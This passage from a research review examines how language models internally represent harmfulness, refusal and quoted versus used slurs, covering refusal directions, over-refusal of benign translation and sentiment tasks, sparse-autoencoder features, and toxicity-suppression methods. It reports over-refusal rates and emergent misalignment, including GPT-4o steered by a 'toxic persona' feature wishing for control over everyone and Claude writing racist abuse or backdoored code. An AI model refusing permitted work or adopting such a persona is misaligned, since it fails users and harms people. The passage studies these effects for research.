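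Zhao and colleagues appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a request about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model interprets the request, while the refusal direction only triggers a refusal.

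The conclusion about the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a direction that only caused refusals would not make a model answer "Certainly". The conclusion about the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is itself a word of refusal. Zhao and colleagues also ran the test on a request about making a bomb, and their slides for the paper show that adding the refusal direction changed the normal answer from "Certainly" to "No". It is more likely that the direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the question than that it makes the model judge bombs harmless. If so, the "No" about the cake doesn't reveal the model's judgement either.

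When the team posted *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised a related objection that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words of refusal. The researcher expected mixed results without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No", with some steered models ignoring the question and declining to answer.

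Other work also supports separating harmfulness from refusal. *HARC* (2026) found distinct directions for the two in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and a similar structure across five model families. In Llama, the directions differed most in late layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning. A probe could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the untuned models, but the push towards refusal was stronger and more specific to harmful prompts after tuning. Tuning therefore seems to attach refusal to a distinction the model has already learned from ordinary text.

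### What the harmfulness direction may track

Harmful and harmless instructions usually differ both in the task requested and in the words used, so "harmfulness" could refer to either. The distinction matters for a moderator's request, which can be harmless even when it contains hostile text.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studied phrasing directly by having GPT-4o delete the explicitly harmful words from harmful requests in a model's safety training data. The remaining text, which the paper calls refusal triggers, was harmless but sounded like the training examples. The hidden states of benign requests were closer to those of the triggers when the model refused the request than when it accepted it. This is compatible with the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, because a refused request can be closer to the triggers than other harmless requests are and still be closer to the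 harmless cluster than to the harmful one.

Hate in particular can be recognised largely from individual words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a simple readout to sort harmful prompts into ten categories from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Its AUC was 0.972 for hate, the highest of the ten, and 0.937 on average. The average was 0.903 after the first layer, when the last token has collected information from earlier tokens only once and the model has barely begun to combine those tokens into phrases. Every prompt in this test was harmful, so the readout only had to distinguish hate from other kinds of harm, such as fraud, and was not tested on distinguishing an insult from a request to translate one.

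The position of the token also makes the harmfulness score harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues used plain instructions, where the last token belongs to the user's own request. But in "Translate this into Hindi: 'Get off this bus, you [SLUR]'", the last token of the instruction is the quotation mark that closes the insult. A researcher could test the effect of position by putting the insult before the instruction, so that the last token belongs to the moderator's words. If the score dropped, the direction would be responding partly to whatever text came last.

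### Sensitive text under different tasks

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied requests of this form. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, answering questions about a supplied passage, decrypting a cipher, and rephrasing. The texts ranged from everyday instructions to the safe but alarming prompts of XSTest and openly harmful requests. One prompt asks for the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" The researchers counted a refusal as an over-refusal if the task was benign, whatever the text. They excluded rephrasing from the benign tasks because a persuasive rewrite of a harmful text can itself do harm. Detoxification is also a kind of rephrasing, so by this standard some of the refusals that Im and colleagues counted as mistakes might not be mistakes.

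The main experiment contained only 48 over-refusals, 28 in translation and 20 in sentiment analysis. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the final token and measured how well the prompts formed clusters, using the silhouette score. For each prompt,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a is 5.5 and b is 10, s is 0.45. If a is 8.3, s is 0.17. Scores near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, and scores near 0 mean that the clusters overlap.

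The average score peaked at 0.45, in layer 12, when the researchers grouped prompts by task, but at only 0.17, in a later layer, when they grouped the prompts within each task by whether the model refused. Translation requests that the model wrongly refused were in the same region as those it carried out, rather than in a region common to refusals. So the refusals do not seem to come from the model losing track of the task.

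Maskey and colleagues then computed two differences of means, both starting from the benign prompts that the model answered. The general refusal direction, r, points towards refused harmful prompts, and the over-refusal direction, v, points towards refused benign ones. In layer 17, the cosine similarity between r and v was 0.41. At that similarity, ablating r leaves about 91% of v's length (√(1 − 0.41²) ≈ 0.91). The over-refusal directions also differed between tasks, so no single direction described them all well.

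A probe distinguished over-refusals from proper refusals with perfect accuracy from the earliest layers, but the researchers warn against taking this as strong evidence that the two differ internally. The harmful instructions and the sensitive texts came from different datasets and used different words, so the probe may have learned to recognise the dataset.

To find which parts of the model cause over-refusal, researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time (a component that moves information between tokens) in a refused prompt with its output from an accepted prompt. Even the most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals, which suggests that many components contribute to refusal.

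The evidence is less clear for other models. Maskey and colleagues repeated the analysis with twelve tasks and two more models. They measured how much of a set of task-specific directions the best single direction could capture.

| Model | Silhouette for tasks | Captured, over-refusal | Captured, proper refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.454 | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.551 | 74.6% | 78.9% |
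| Gemma 3 4B | 0.445 | 67.3% | 73.5% |

Tasks form clear clusters in all three models, but Llama is the only one in which over-refusal is much harder to capture with one direction than proper refusal is. The cosine similarity between the two refusal directions was 0.90 in Gemma, and even in Llama it was 0.67 with the larger set of tasks. The researchers therefore describe their over-refusal result as established for Llama and weaker in the other models.

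### Which tasks lead to refusal

The twelve tasks produced very different rates of over-refusal.

| Task | Over-refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the text | 18 of 49 | 36.7% |
| Classify its sentiment | 13 of 47 | 27.7% |
| List its keywords | 155 of 645 | 24.0% |
| Draft a message based on it | 12 of 186 | 6.5% |
| Label each word's part of speech | 3 of 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffle its words | 1 of 186 | 0.5% |

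The tasks used different numbers of texts, so some of the variation may come from the texts rather than the tasks. But these rates are hard to explain by wording alone, since all the tasks involve sensitive texts. Having to write the words does not explain them either. The model almost never refused to shuffle a text's words, which requires writing all of them, but it refused more than a quarter of the time to classify sentiment, which requires writing only "positive", "negative" or "neutral".

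The tasks with the lowest rates in the table treat the text as a string of words, the purest kind of mention, while those with the highest rates require the model to interpret it. Perhaps the model is more likely to react to a text as if the user were saying it when the task depends on the text's meaning. This is only one reading of a pattern in a few tasks, and Maskey and colleagues did not test it.

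### Steering within a task

If over-refusal differs from task to task, the correction should too. Removing the general refusal direction also reduces proper refusals, and in Llama it reduced them more than the mistaken ones. Maskey and colleagues compared this removal with task-conditioned steering, a method from their earlier work that adjusts hidden states within the subspace for the current task.

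Task-conditioned steering reduced over-refusal from 55% to zero. Proper refusals fell as well, from 65% to 30%, so the method was more selective but far from harmless. The researchers summarise the trade-off as

suppression ratio = (fall in over-refusal) / (fall in proper refusal)

which is (55 − 0)/(65 − 30) ≈ 1.57. A ratio above 1 means that the intervention removed more mistaken refusals than proper ones, in percentage points, but it can look good even when the loss of proper refusals is unacceptable. The figures come from a single run on one small model. Maskey and colleagues recommend using such steering only for tasks that a developer has specified in advance as benign, with checks that harmful requests still meet with refusal.

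A fall in refusals doesn't guarantee useful answers. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, notes that research on over-refusal usually checks whether a model complies, not how good its response is. In Maskey and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o sorted replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. If a user asked for a translation of a quoted question and a steered model answered the question instead, its reply might count as a direct answer even though the model had confused mention with use.

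### Whether the task reveals the mention

In these prompts, the task nearly determines whether the text is a mention. For example, anyone who writes "Translate the following sentence" and then quotes a sentence is mentioning it. But a model whose hidden states identify the task may not also represent the hostile text as a mention.

However, the clusters might reflect prompt templates rather than tasks. All the prompts for a task share a template, so the task is easy to identify from the instruction alone, and a probe could identify it with 80% accuracy in the first layer and 99% by the sixth. To check, a researcher could phrase each instruction in many ways, hold out some phrasings for testing, and add prompts that contain words such as "translate" without asking for a translation.

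Even a hidden state that encodes the task itself need not encode which words are mentioned. Consider two invented requests:

- Translate this: "Good morning, you [SLUR]."
- Translate this, you [SLUR]: "Good morning."

Both requests are for a translation and contain the same words, so a task probe should give the same result for both. The user mentions the slur in the top request but insults the model in the bottom one. To tell the requests apart, the model has to represent where the quotation begins and ends, and whose words are inside it.

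The task also does not reveal the user's attitude. A moderator and a man who wants to abuse his neighbour in Hindi may both ask for a translation of the same insult. If the man adds "so that I can shout it at her tonight", the task is still translation, but the request is no longer benign. Steering conditioned only on the task would make the model more willing to help both.

The choice of texts limits what these experiments can show about slurs. Most of the sensitive texts from XSTest, and from JailbreakBench, which supplied the openly harmful requests, are questions or instructions about something dangerous. A model can mistake a quoted question for the user's own and refuse for the same reason it would if the user had asked. A quoted insult contains no request, so a refusal to translate it must have another cause, for instance that the model avoids the word or reacts to the name of the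 group. Maskey and colleagues examined hidden states but mostly used dangerous requests, and the study by Im and colleagues, which used real hate speech, did not examine hidden states. Running the Maskey experiment on the hate-speech texts, with both translation and word-shuffling as tasks, would show whether the hidden states for an over-refused insult also stay within the cluster for its task.

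## Individual features for slurs, hatred and talk about prejudice

A sparse autoencoder might avoid the mixing that spoils a difference of means, because it doesn't require researchers to choose two sets of texts to compare. If a model represents slurs, contempt and quotation separately, the autoencoder's dictionary could contain a separate feature for each. Dictionaries contain features with descriptions like these, but researchers have rarely tested them on texts that differ only in who endorses the words.

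### Features for bigotry and features for discussing it

Templeton and colleagues found many features for racism, sexism, hatred and slurs in Claude 3 Sonnet. They left these features out of their main discussion because the texts that activate them most are so offensive, but published short descriptions of them. Judging by these descriptions, some features seem to be active when a writer expresses prejudice, and others when a writer discusses a related subject.

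| Expression | Discussion |
|---|---|
| Hateful views about ethnic or religious groups | Whether women should hold positions of power |
| Racist claims about crime | Women's abilities, often compared favourably with men's |
| Racial slurs, especially the N-word | Gender disparities in professions |
| Slurs about sexual orientation and gender identity | The debunking of myths and misconceptions |

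The left column is about race, religion and sexuality, while the right is mostly about women, so the features may differ in subject rather than in the writer's attitude. A fairer test would compare a feature for racial slurs with one for discussion of racial slurs. The published list has no such pair, but it is a small selection from millions of features. Claude also wrote most of the descriptions, so the choice between "expressions", "discussions" and "mentions" is partly Claude's.

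The closest pair of features concerns gender. One is active on stereotypes that treat certain traits as masculine or feminine, and the other on awareness of gender bias in professions, such as a remark that most schoolteachers are women but most professors are men. Templeton and colleagues tested the awareness feature by asking Claude to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Before they changed the feature, Claude gave five endings, three with "she" and two with "he". When they set it to five times its maximum, Claude gave two endings, both with a female nurse, and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession and that stereotypes can influence how people talk about jobs.

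So a feature for talking about a stereotype made Claude follow the stereotype as well as comment on it. This was a single prompt, but something similar happened with computer code. When the researchers strengthened a feature described as "discussion of backdoors" (hidden ways into a program), Claude wrote a program with a backdoor.

Templeton and colleagues find it encouraging that features often respond both to examples of a thing and to abstract discussion of it, because a feature found through discussion of a danger might also detect the danger itself. For moderation this is a drawback, because a moderator can't use a hatred feature to distinguish hatred from an essay about hatred if the feature responds equally to both.

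Some features may separate similar words by the speaker's attitude. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different sizes. The smallest has a feature for sycophantic praise, and the largest has one for sarcastic praise, such as forum comments that call somebody a genius and mean the opposite. Sperber and Wilson would class the sarcastic comments as echoic mentions, so this feature is the closest in the list to one for mention without quotation marks. However, the published examples of sycophancy come from dialogue with emperors and masters, and many of the sarcastic ones come from online arguments, so the features may partly distinguish genres. Since the two features come from different dictionaries, the one for sycophantic praise might also be active on sarcastic praise.

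### A harm feature that contributes to refusal

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features that contributed to a refusal. They asked Claude for instructions to make methamphetamine, started its reply with "I", and estimated how much each feature contributed to "cannot" as the next word. A broad harm feature, which is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, contributed the most.

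The method, attribution, estimates how much a feature affects the model's choice between two possible next words. On two other prompts, attributions had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effects of ablating the features, while the features' activation strengths had a correlation of only 0.12. A feature can therefore be highly active on a slur and hardly affect what the model writes.

If a quoted slur activates the harm feature, the feature might push Claude towards "cannot" even when the user only wants a translation. This could explain some over-refusals, but the experiment used a drug request that Claude was right to refuse. The researchers also characterised the feature from ordinary documents, not from conversations with a chatbot. The feature probably represents unpleasant subject matter, and later layers use it to produce a refusal, so it may not be the same as the general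 refusal direction.

### Hatred at twenty times its maximum

To strengthen a feature, Templeton and colleagues replace its natural strength f with a fixed value F, which changes the hidden state to

h′ = h + (F − f)d

where d is the feature's direction. They do this on every token of the prompt and the reply. F is usually no more than ten times the highest strength they observed in ordinary text.

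In one case, researchers set a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation. Claude alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for writing it. It called its own words "racist hate speech from a deplorable bot" and wrote that it should be removed from the internet. The researchers found this unnerving and thought it suggested some kind of internal conflict.

One reading is that abuse and its condemnation share a feature. People often condemn racist language right after someone uses it, so a feature for the whole subject would be active on both, and strengthening it would make both more likely. The nurse and backdoor experiments partly support this reading, because strengthening a feature for discussing a subject also affected what Claude did.

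The rival reading is that the feature produces only abuse, and the condemnation is a reaction to it. Claude reads its own earlier words as it writes each new one, so later layers can recognise the abuse once it is written, and Claude's training not to write such things can lead it to condemn the abuse for a few sentences. But the feature remains fixed at its high value and eventually causes Claude to write abuse again. This explains why Claude alternated and why it attacked itself rather than racists in general. A shared feature alone explains neither, so the rival reading seems better, but both could be partly true.

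On either reading, the feature's strength can't have caused Claude to switch from abuse to self-condemnation, because it was the same in both kinds of sentence. Other parts of the hidden state must have determined which kind Claude wrote, so a monitor that read only this feature would have missed the change.

Two experiments would help decide between the readings. A researcher could paste the abuse into Claude's reply without strengthening any feature and let Claude continue. If Claude condemned itself just as harshly, a shared feature would not be needed to explain the condemnation. The researcher could also measure how strongly the feature activates, without intervention, on matched insults and rebuttals. High activation on both would favour a shared feature, provided the rebuttals did not repeat the slur.

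The extreme setting, 20 times the maximum, is another reason for caution because it may push the hidden states into a range where the feature behaves differently than it does in ordinary text. At about 100 times the maximum, Claude usually produces nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

### Quoting a villain and speaking as one

Further training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make a model malicious in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, one model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to get money.

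In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features to find the cause of this misalignment in GPT-4o. They measured how much each feature's average strength on 44 test questions rose after the harmful training, then steered the original model with the 1,000 features that had risen most. The feature they call the "toxic persona" made the model misbehave most. Subtracting it from the retrained models made them behave better.

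The web texts that activate this feature most are mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. In one published example, two German airmen from the Second World War joke about firing at mansions. Another is an Australian news report on a mock award for sexist remarks. It quotes a slogan about rape that some students had printed on drink holders, and the award's organiser puts the students at the top of the worst list in recent memory. The jokes and the slogan are both mentions, and the report presents the slogan as a disgrace.

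When the researchers added the same feature to GPT-4o's hidden states, however, the model's own answers were in a villain's voice. When a prompt offered it one wish, the model answered with unlimited control over everybody's lives.

A feature that represents a villain's way of talking, regardless of who reports it, would explain both results. In the news report, the model also has information that the reporter is quoting someone. Steering adds the villain's way of talking without that information, so the model answers as the villain. Quoting a villain and adopting his voice would then share a component without being the same internal state. If this is right, weakening the feature to prevent malicious answers could also make it harder for the model to write a convincing villain or report what one said.

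To test this, a researcher could strengthen the feature while the model writes a news report. If only the quotations became nastier, the feature would track the person being quoted. If the reporter's own sentences also became nastier, it would track whoever is writing.

Some evidence suggests that the feature responds more to adopting a voice than to other uses of harmful material. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI collected 15,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some tell the model to play a character without scruples. Others can present a harmful request as, for instance, historical research or fiction. The feature's peak strength separated the character prompts from the other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93, and from harmless prompts with 0.96. But the character prompts also describe the character in detail, so the feature may be responding to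 the description rather than to the instruction to play the role.

The examples are also hard to interpret word by word, because the feature is often strongest on words that reveal little about its meaning. It seems to track a quality of long passages. In the news report, it could be responding to the slogan or to the whole discussion of sexism.

Sarcasm raises the same problem. Several of the other features that were most effective at producing misbehaviour were for sarcasm. One responds to long passages of mock advice, and its top texts include an article that satirises sexism by pretending to teach executives how to create a hostile workplace. Strengthening this feature nevertheless made GPT-4o more likely to give malicious answers. The dictionary has separate features for sarcasm in third-person reports and for sarcastic lines from fictional characters. Their directions are more similar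 than those of random features but not identical, so the model seems to represent something about the setting as well as the sarcasm itself.

The word "persona" may suggest more than the evidence supports, because a malicious model may not simply be playing a villain. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes the general malice to the strengthening of characters that the model learned from its original training text. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), three models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters. The characters scored low on care and fairness, but none of them reproduced the answers of models trained on insecure code. Another character might have, and the questionnaire did not test the feature directly.

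### Quotation marks, "I" and other speakers

Claude 3 Sonnet has features that could help it keep track of who is talking. According to their descriptions, one is active on quotation marks and reported speech, another on first-person words such as "I" and "me", and a third on speakers in a dialogue. The dialogue feature can also affect whose voice the model adopts. Setting it to minus two times its maximum made Claude write "I am a person who is here to help you" instead of introducing itself as an AI from Anthropic.

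The quotation feature may not match its description. Templeton and colleagues found it while looking for features that are active when a user asks Claude about itself, with questions such as "How do you feel?", but inactive when the user asks about the weather. These questions don't quote anyone, so the feature may also relate to personal testimony or to an answer Claude is about to give. It could also miss borrowed words without quotation marks, which made up most of the counter-speech that Gligorić and colleagues studied.

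The evidence on speakers is stronger for emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracks emotions separately for the two speakers. But no published study appears to have tested whether any feature distinguishes a slur the current speaker uses from one they attribute to someone else.

A model could distinguish using a slur from mentioning one without having a single feature for quoted slurs. If a feature for slurs and a feature for quotation are both active on the same word, a later layer can combine them. Failing to find a "quoted slur" feature is therefore weak evidence that the model can't recognise quoted slurs.

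The combination would still not show whether the writer endorses the slur. In the earlier sentences about the driver, "quite rightly" and "disgracefully" each introduce a quoted slur, so both sentences would activate the two features. The model also needs a signal for whether the writer agrees. One feature in the Claude list is active on text that expresses an opinion or stance, but its description doesn't indicate whose opinion it is or whether the writer is for or against.

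### How far to trust a feature's label

Labelling a feature by the texts that activate it most strongly can mislead. In the earlier toy case, abuse scored 3.16 along the mixed direction and neutral quotation scored 2.85. If a feature had those strengths, its top examples would all be abuse and a reader would naturally label it "hatred", even though it would be nearly as active on court testimony.

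Templeton and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that the hateful features can become active without a racist tirade, and that weaker activity can accompany subtler discrimination. For a few simple features, they had another Claude model rate how well texts fitted the feature's description. The texts that activated the feature most strongly fitted well, and those that activated it more weakly fitted less well. This check shows whether the concept is present when the feature is active. They found it much harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which a moderator would also need to know.

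A large dictionary may contain several narrow features where a small one has a single broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. The 34-million-feature dictionary divides slurs by target, with one feature for racial slurs and another for slurs about sexuality and gender identity. A different dictionary might divide them by whether the writer is quoting. Templeton and colleagues had seen no sign that splitting misled them, but they list it as one way their conclusions could be wrong.

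The Claude dictionaries don't capture all the information in the model's hidden states. They account for at least 65% of the variation, and the researchers think they may have found only a tiny fraction of the model's features. Endorsement could be represented in what the dictionaries miss.

### Are neurons a better unit?

Researchers could study the model's own neurons instead of training an SAE. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Many researchers gave up on interpreting neurons because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The Claude study supported this decision. Its features were easier to describe than randomly chosen neurons, and most of those it checked did not simply duplicate a neuron, since 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

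In 2026 several researchers challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood directly. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in Qwen3-32B. By his preliminary estimate, roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

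*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised subnetworks raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of a neuron also predicted whether it would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text.

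Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the hidden state. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B had seemingly unrelated inputs, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but added the name "John" for both. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention "John".

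*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is a sceptical reply to the Goodfire essays by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. More neurons per token means more to inspect, even if each one is easy to understand.

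The dispute may not be settled soon. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models into components and towards research with nearer-term uses in safety.

The outcome may matter less for separating use from mention, because abuse and condemnation of abuse are related concepts, and a neuron that responds to both would count as clean by these standards. Cammarata describes neurons that expand to cover related ideas, such as one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". A slur neuron could similarly come to detect discussion of slurs and still have "one main job". The John neuron shows a related problem. A neuron that adds the slur to both a witness's quotation and an insult would have a consistent output without distinguishing mention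 from use.

Testing descriptions against random text wouldn't reveal the problem either. A description such as "hatred of [GROUP]" would easily distinguish texts with the slur from recipes. A harder and more useful test would be to use the description to predict the neuron's activity on an insult and on a report of the same insult.

The method of selection can also hide the distinction. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, looked for "hate" neurons in GPT-2 large, an old and fairly small model. They averaged the hidden states of 2,000 Wikipedia comments labelled as hateful, fed the result into the model, and switched off one neuron at a time. Each neuron's score was

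E = Σ |log p(word without the neuron) − log p(word with the neuron)|

summed over a list of words that represent hate. The ten neurons with the highest scores became the hate neurons. The average comes from hateful comments alone, with no harmless comments to compare, so it includes whatever Wikipedia comments have in common. The score then measures only changes in the probability of the listed words. A neuron that helps the model quote a slur accurately could score as highly as one that helps it insult people. Because of the absolute value, so could a neuron that makes slurs less likely.

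*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons, without a trained dictionary, to detect harmful text. It chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Beating keyword search, which can't distinguish an insult from a quotation of it, is encouraging but doesn't show that the neurons can. They could do better by recognising harmful requests that contain no obvious keywords, and still flag moderators who quote slurs.

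## Experiments that suppress toxicity inside the model

Researchers often look for toxic neurons and features because they want to weaken them. In a typical experiment they change the model, give it the beginnings of sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, and let it write about 20 more tokens. A classifier then scores these continuations for toxicity. To check that the model still works, researchers usually also measure its perplexity on ordinary text such as Wikipedia:

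perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave each token before reading it. A model that gave every token a probability of one in six would have a perplexity of 6. The worse a model predicts the text, the higher its perplexity.

Neither measure tests quotation, so the likely effect on quotation has to come from looking at what each method targets and what it changes.

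### Subtracting a probe from GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked with GPT-2 medium, an early model with 24 layers. They trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments from Jigsaw, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe used the last layer's hidden states, averaged over all the tokens of a comment, and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. That accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds, because only about one comment in ten is toxic in another Jigsaw collection, and with that mix, labelling every comment non-toxic would be right 90% of the time.

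Lee and colleagues then compared the probe's direction with the vectors that GPT-2's neurons add to the hidden state. They picked the closest matches and listed the words each one makes more likely. Several promote swear words or sexual words. One promotes "disgrace", "shameful", "coward" and "unacceptable", words people use both to condemn abuse and to deliver it. So the probe's direction seems to contain some of the vocabulary of moral disapproval, as one would expect if many toxic comments in the training data were angry replies. Weakening the "disgrace" vector could make it harder for a model to finish "He called my sister a [SLUR], and it was" with "a vile thing to say".

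To suppress toxicity, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's activations. They tried both the probe itself and the vector of a single neuron that promotes swear words, and compared each with preference training by DPO. They used Perspective to score the continuations of 1,199 prompts chosen for eliciting extremely toxic text.

| Intervention | Toxicity | Perplexity |
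|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.70 |
| Subtract the probe | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Subtract one neuron's vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Train with DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

One of the published prompts is "You are such a piece of", which GPT-2 normally continues with a swear word. Subtracting the single neuron's vector changed the continuation to "work", followed by text about a project. The toxicity score falls, but "You are such a piece of work" is still an insult, so the edit changed the wording without changing the speaker's attitude.

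The DPO result shows that a model can stop writing offensive words without losing the ability to write them. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 24,576 pairs of continuations, one toxic and one harmless. Afterwards the toxic neurons' vectors were almost unchanged, but the hidden states had shifted slightly, so they activated those neurons less. When the researchers made seven of the neurons ten times as sensitive, toxicity returned to 0.458. Such a model might still be able to quote a slur if the context of a quotation activated the neurons, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. They used their probe to generate the toxic half of each pair, so anything the probe misclassifies as toxic could have entered the training data.

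*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) trained other models on the same English pairs and tested them in 17 languages. mGPT, a small multilingual model, wrote 25 continuations of each prompt. Training reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 46.8% to 3.9%.

In two of the paper's three examples, the trained model turned a threat into something that somebody else had said, so a use became a mention. The paper does not discuss this. The English prompt is a first-person threat to kill [GROUP]. Before training, mGPT continued the threat. After training, its continuation ended with "she said, according to the release". The Spanish continuation closed the quotation in the same way and moved on to a news report. The Chinese continuation did not do this, and three examples can't show how common it is. But turning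 a threat into a quotation is a real way to make hateful text less toxic, and the examples suggest that this training left the model able to write quotations, at least when the hateful words were already in the prompt.

### Dampening neurons that detect toxic text

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, chose neurons by how well they distinguish toxic text from other text. Their method, AURA, uses 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw. For each neuron and sentence, the researchers recorded the neuron's highest activation on any token. They then used these values to compute the neuron's AUC for telling toxic sentences from non-toxic ones. If the AUC is above 0.5, AURA multiplies the neuron's output by

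a = 1 − 2(AUC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than chance and keeps its full output. At an AUC of 0.75 it keeps half, and at 1 its output is set to zero.

Using each neuron's highest activation in a sentence favours neurons that respond to single words. If a neuron responds equally to a slur in an insult and in court testimony, both sentences get the same value, even if the rest of the testimony makes clear that someone else said it. The dampening is also permanent and applies to every text. Suau and colleagues suspect that a version that acted only when it detected the unwanted behaviour would preserve more of the model's abilities.

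AURA does well by the usual measures. In Mistral-7B it reduced the toxicity score from 0.380 to 0.173 and raised perplexity on Wikipedia only from 6.24 to 6.96. The average score on five tests of common sense and general knowledge did not change.

Suau and colleagues also measured perplexity on toxic Jigsaw comments, including those that attack people for their identity.

| Model | Wikipedia, before and after | Identity hate, before and after |
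|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.2 → 6.9 | 150 → 299 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.0 → 9.5 | 267 → 407 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 → 8.0 | 43 → 1,369 |

They count the increases in perplexity on hateful text as a success, because the model now assigns such text a low probability. That is right for a model that only has to write polite prose, but the model has also become much worse at predicting what hateful people write. In Llama 2, the typical probability of each token in these comments fell about thirtyfold. A model that transcribes a trial or completes a damaged record of abuse has to predict such words. A context such as "the passenger shouted" might still make a slur probable enough for these tasks. A researcher could test this by comparing the perplexity of the same slur in an insult and in testimony.

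One example suggests that AURA affects more than slurs and swear words. When told to complete "Giraffes are" without saying anything nice, Falcon-7B-instruct wrote that giraffes were ugly, stupid or overrated. With AURA, it wrote that they were large, hoofed mammals. So AURA removed even mild contempt, which a filter for slurs would have missed. It also made the model stop following the instruction, which would be a problem for a novelist who wanted a rude character.

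Human annotators compared continuations from seven models with and without AURA. They judged the AURA version less toxic in 35% of cases and the original less toxic in 14%. They also judged the AURA version less coherent in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. These judgments are better evidence than a classifier's score alone, but they don't separate quoting offensive language from using it. The annotators had to say which continuation contained more "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language", and a faithful quotation of an insult also contains such language.

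### Steering with features for profanity

The sparse autoencoder experiments should be more precise, because they can change one feature out of thousands. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. To find features, they fed a list of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through the autoencoder. They took either the five features with the strongest activation or the ten that were active on the most tokens, and discarded any whose descriptions looked irrelevant, which left three to eight features in each layer.

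A list of bad words is an almost pure sample of offensive wording, because nobody is using the words to say anything to anyone. Researchers can use it to find features for slurs, but not to distinguish them from features for contempt. The procedure also didn't include harmless texts containing the same words, which Templeton and colleagues' "negative" prompts would have supplied. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may overlook toxicity that depends on context.

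They then tried both ablating the features and steering against them. To steer, they subtracted a fixed amount of the feature's direction d from the hidden state of token t:

h′ₜ = hₜ − mₜαd

The amount α is the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data, multiplied by a strength between 0.5 and 2.5. The switch mₜ is 1 or 0, and three rules determine when it is 1. In the table, e is the vector the autoencoder uses to detect the feature, and θ is a threshold equal to a tenth of the highest activation.

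| Rule | When mₜ is 1 |
|---|---|
| Constant | on every token of every text |
| Per input | on every token of a text, if e · h is above θ on at least one of them |
| Per token | only on tokens where e · h is above θ |

If several features pass the threshold, the per-token rule subtracts them all, while the per-input rule uses only the most active one. For constant steering, Goyal and colleagues tried one feature at a time and reported the best.

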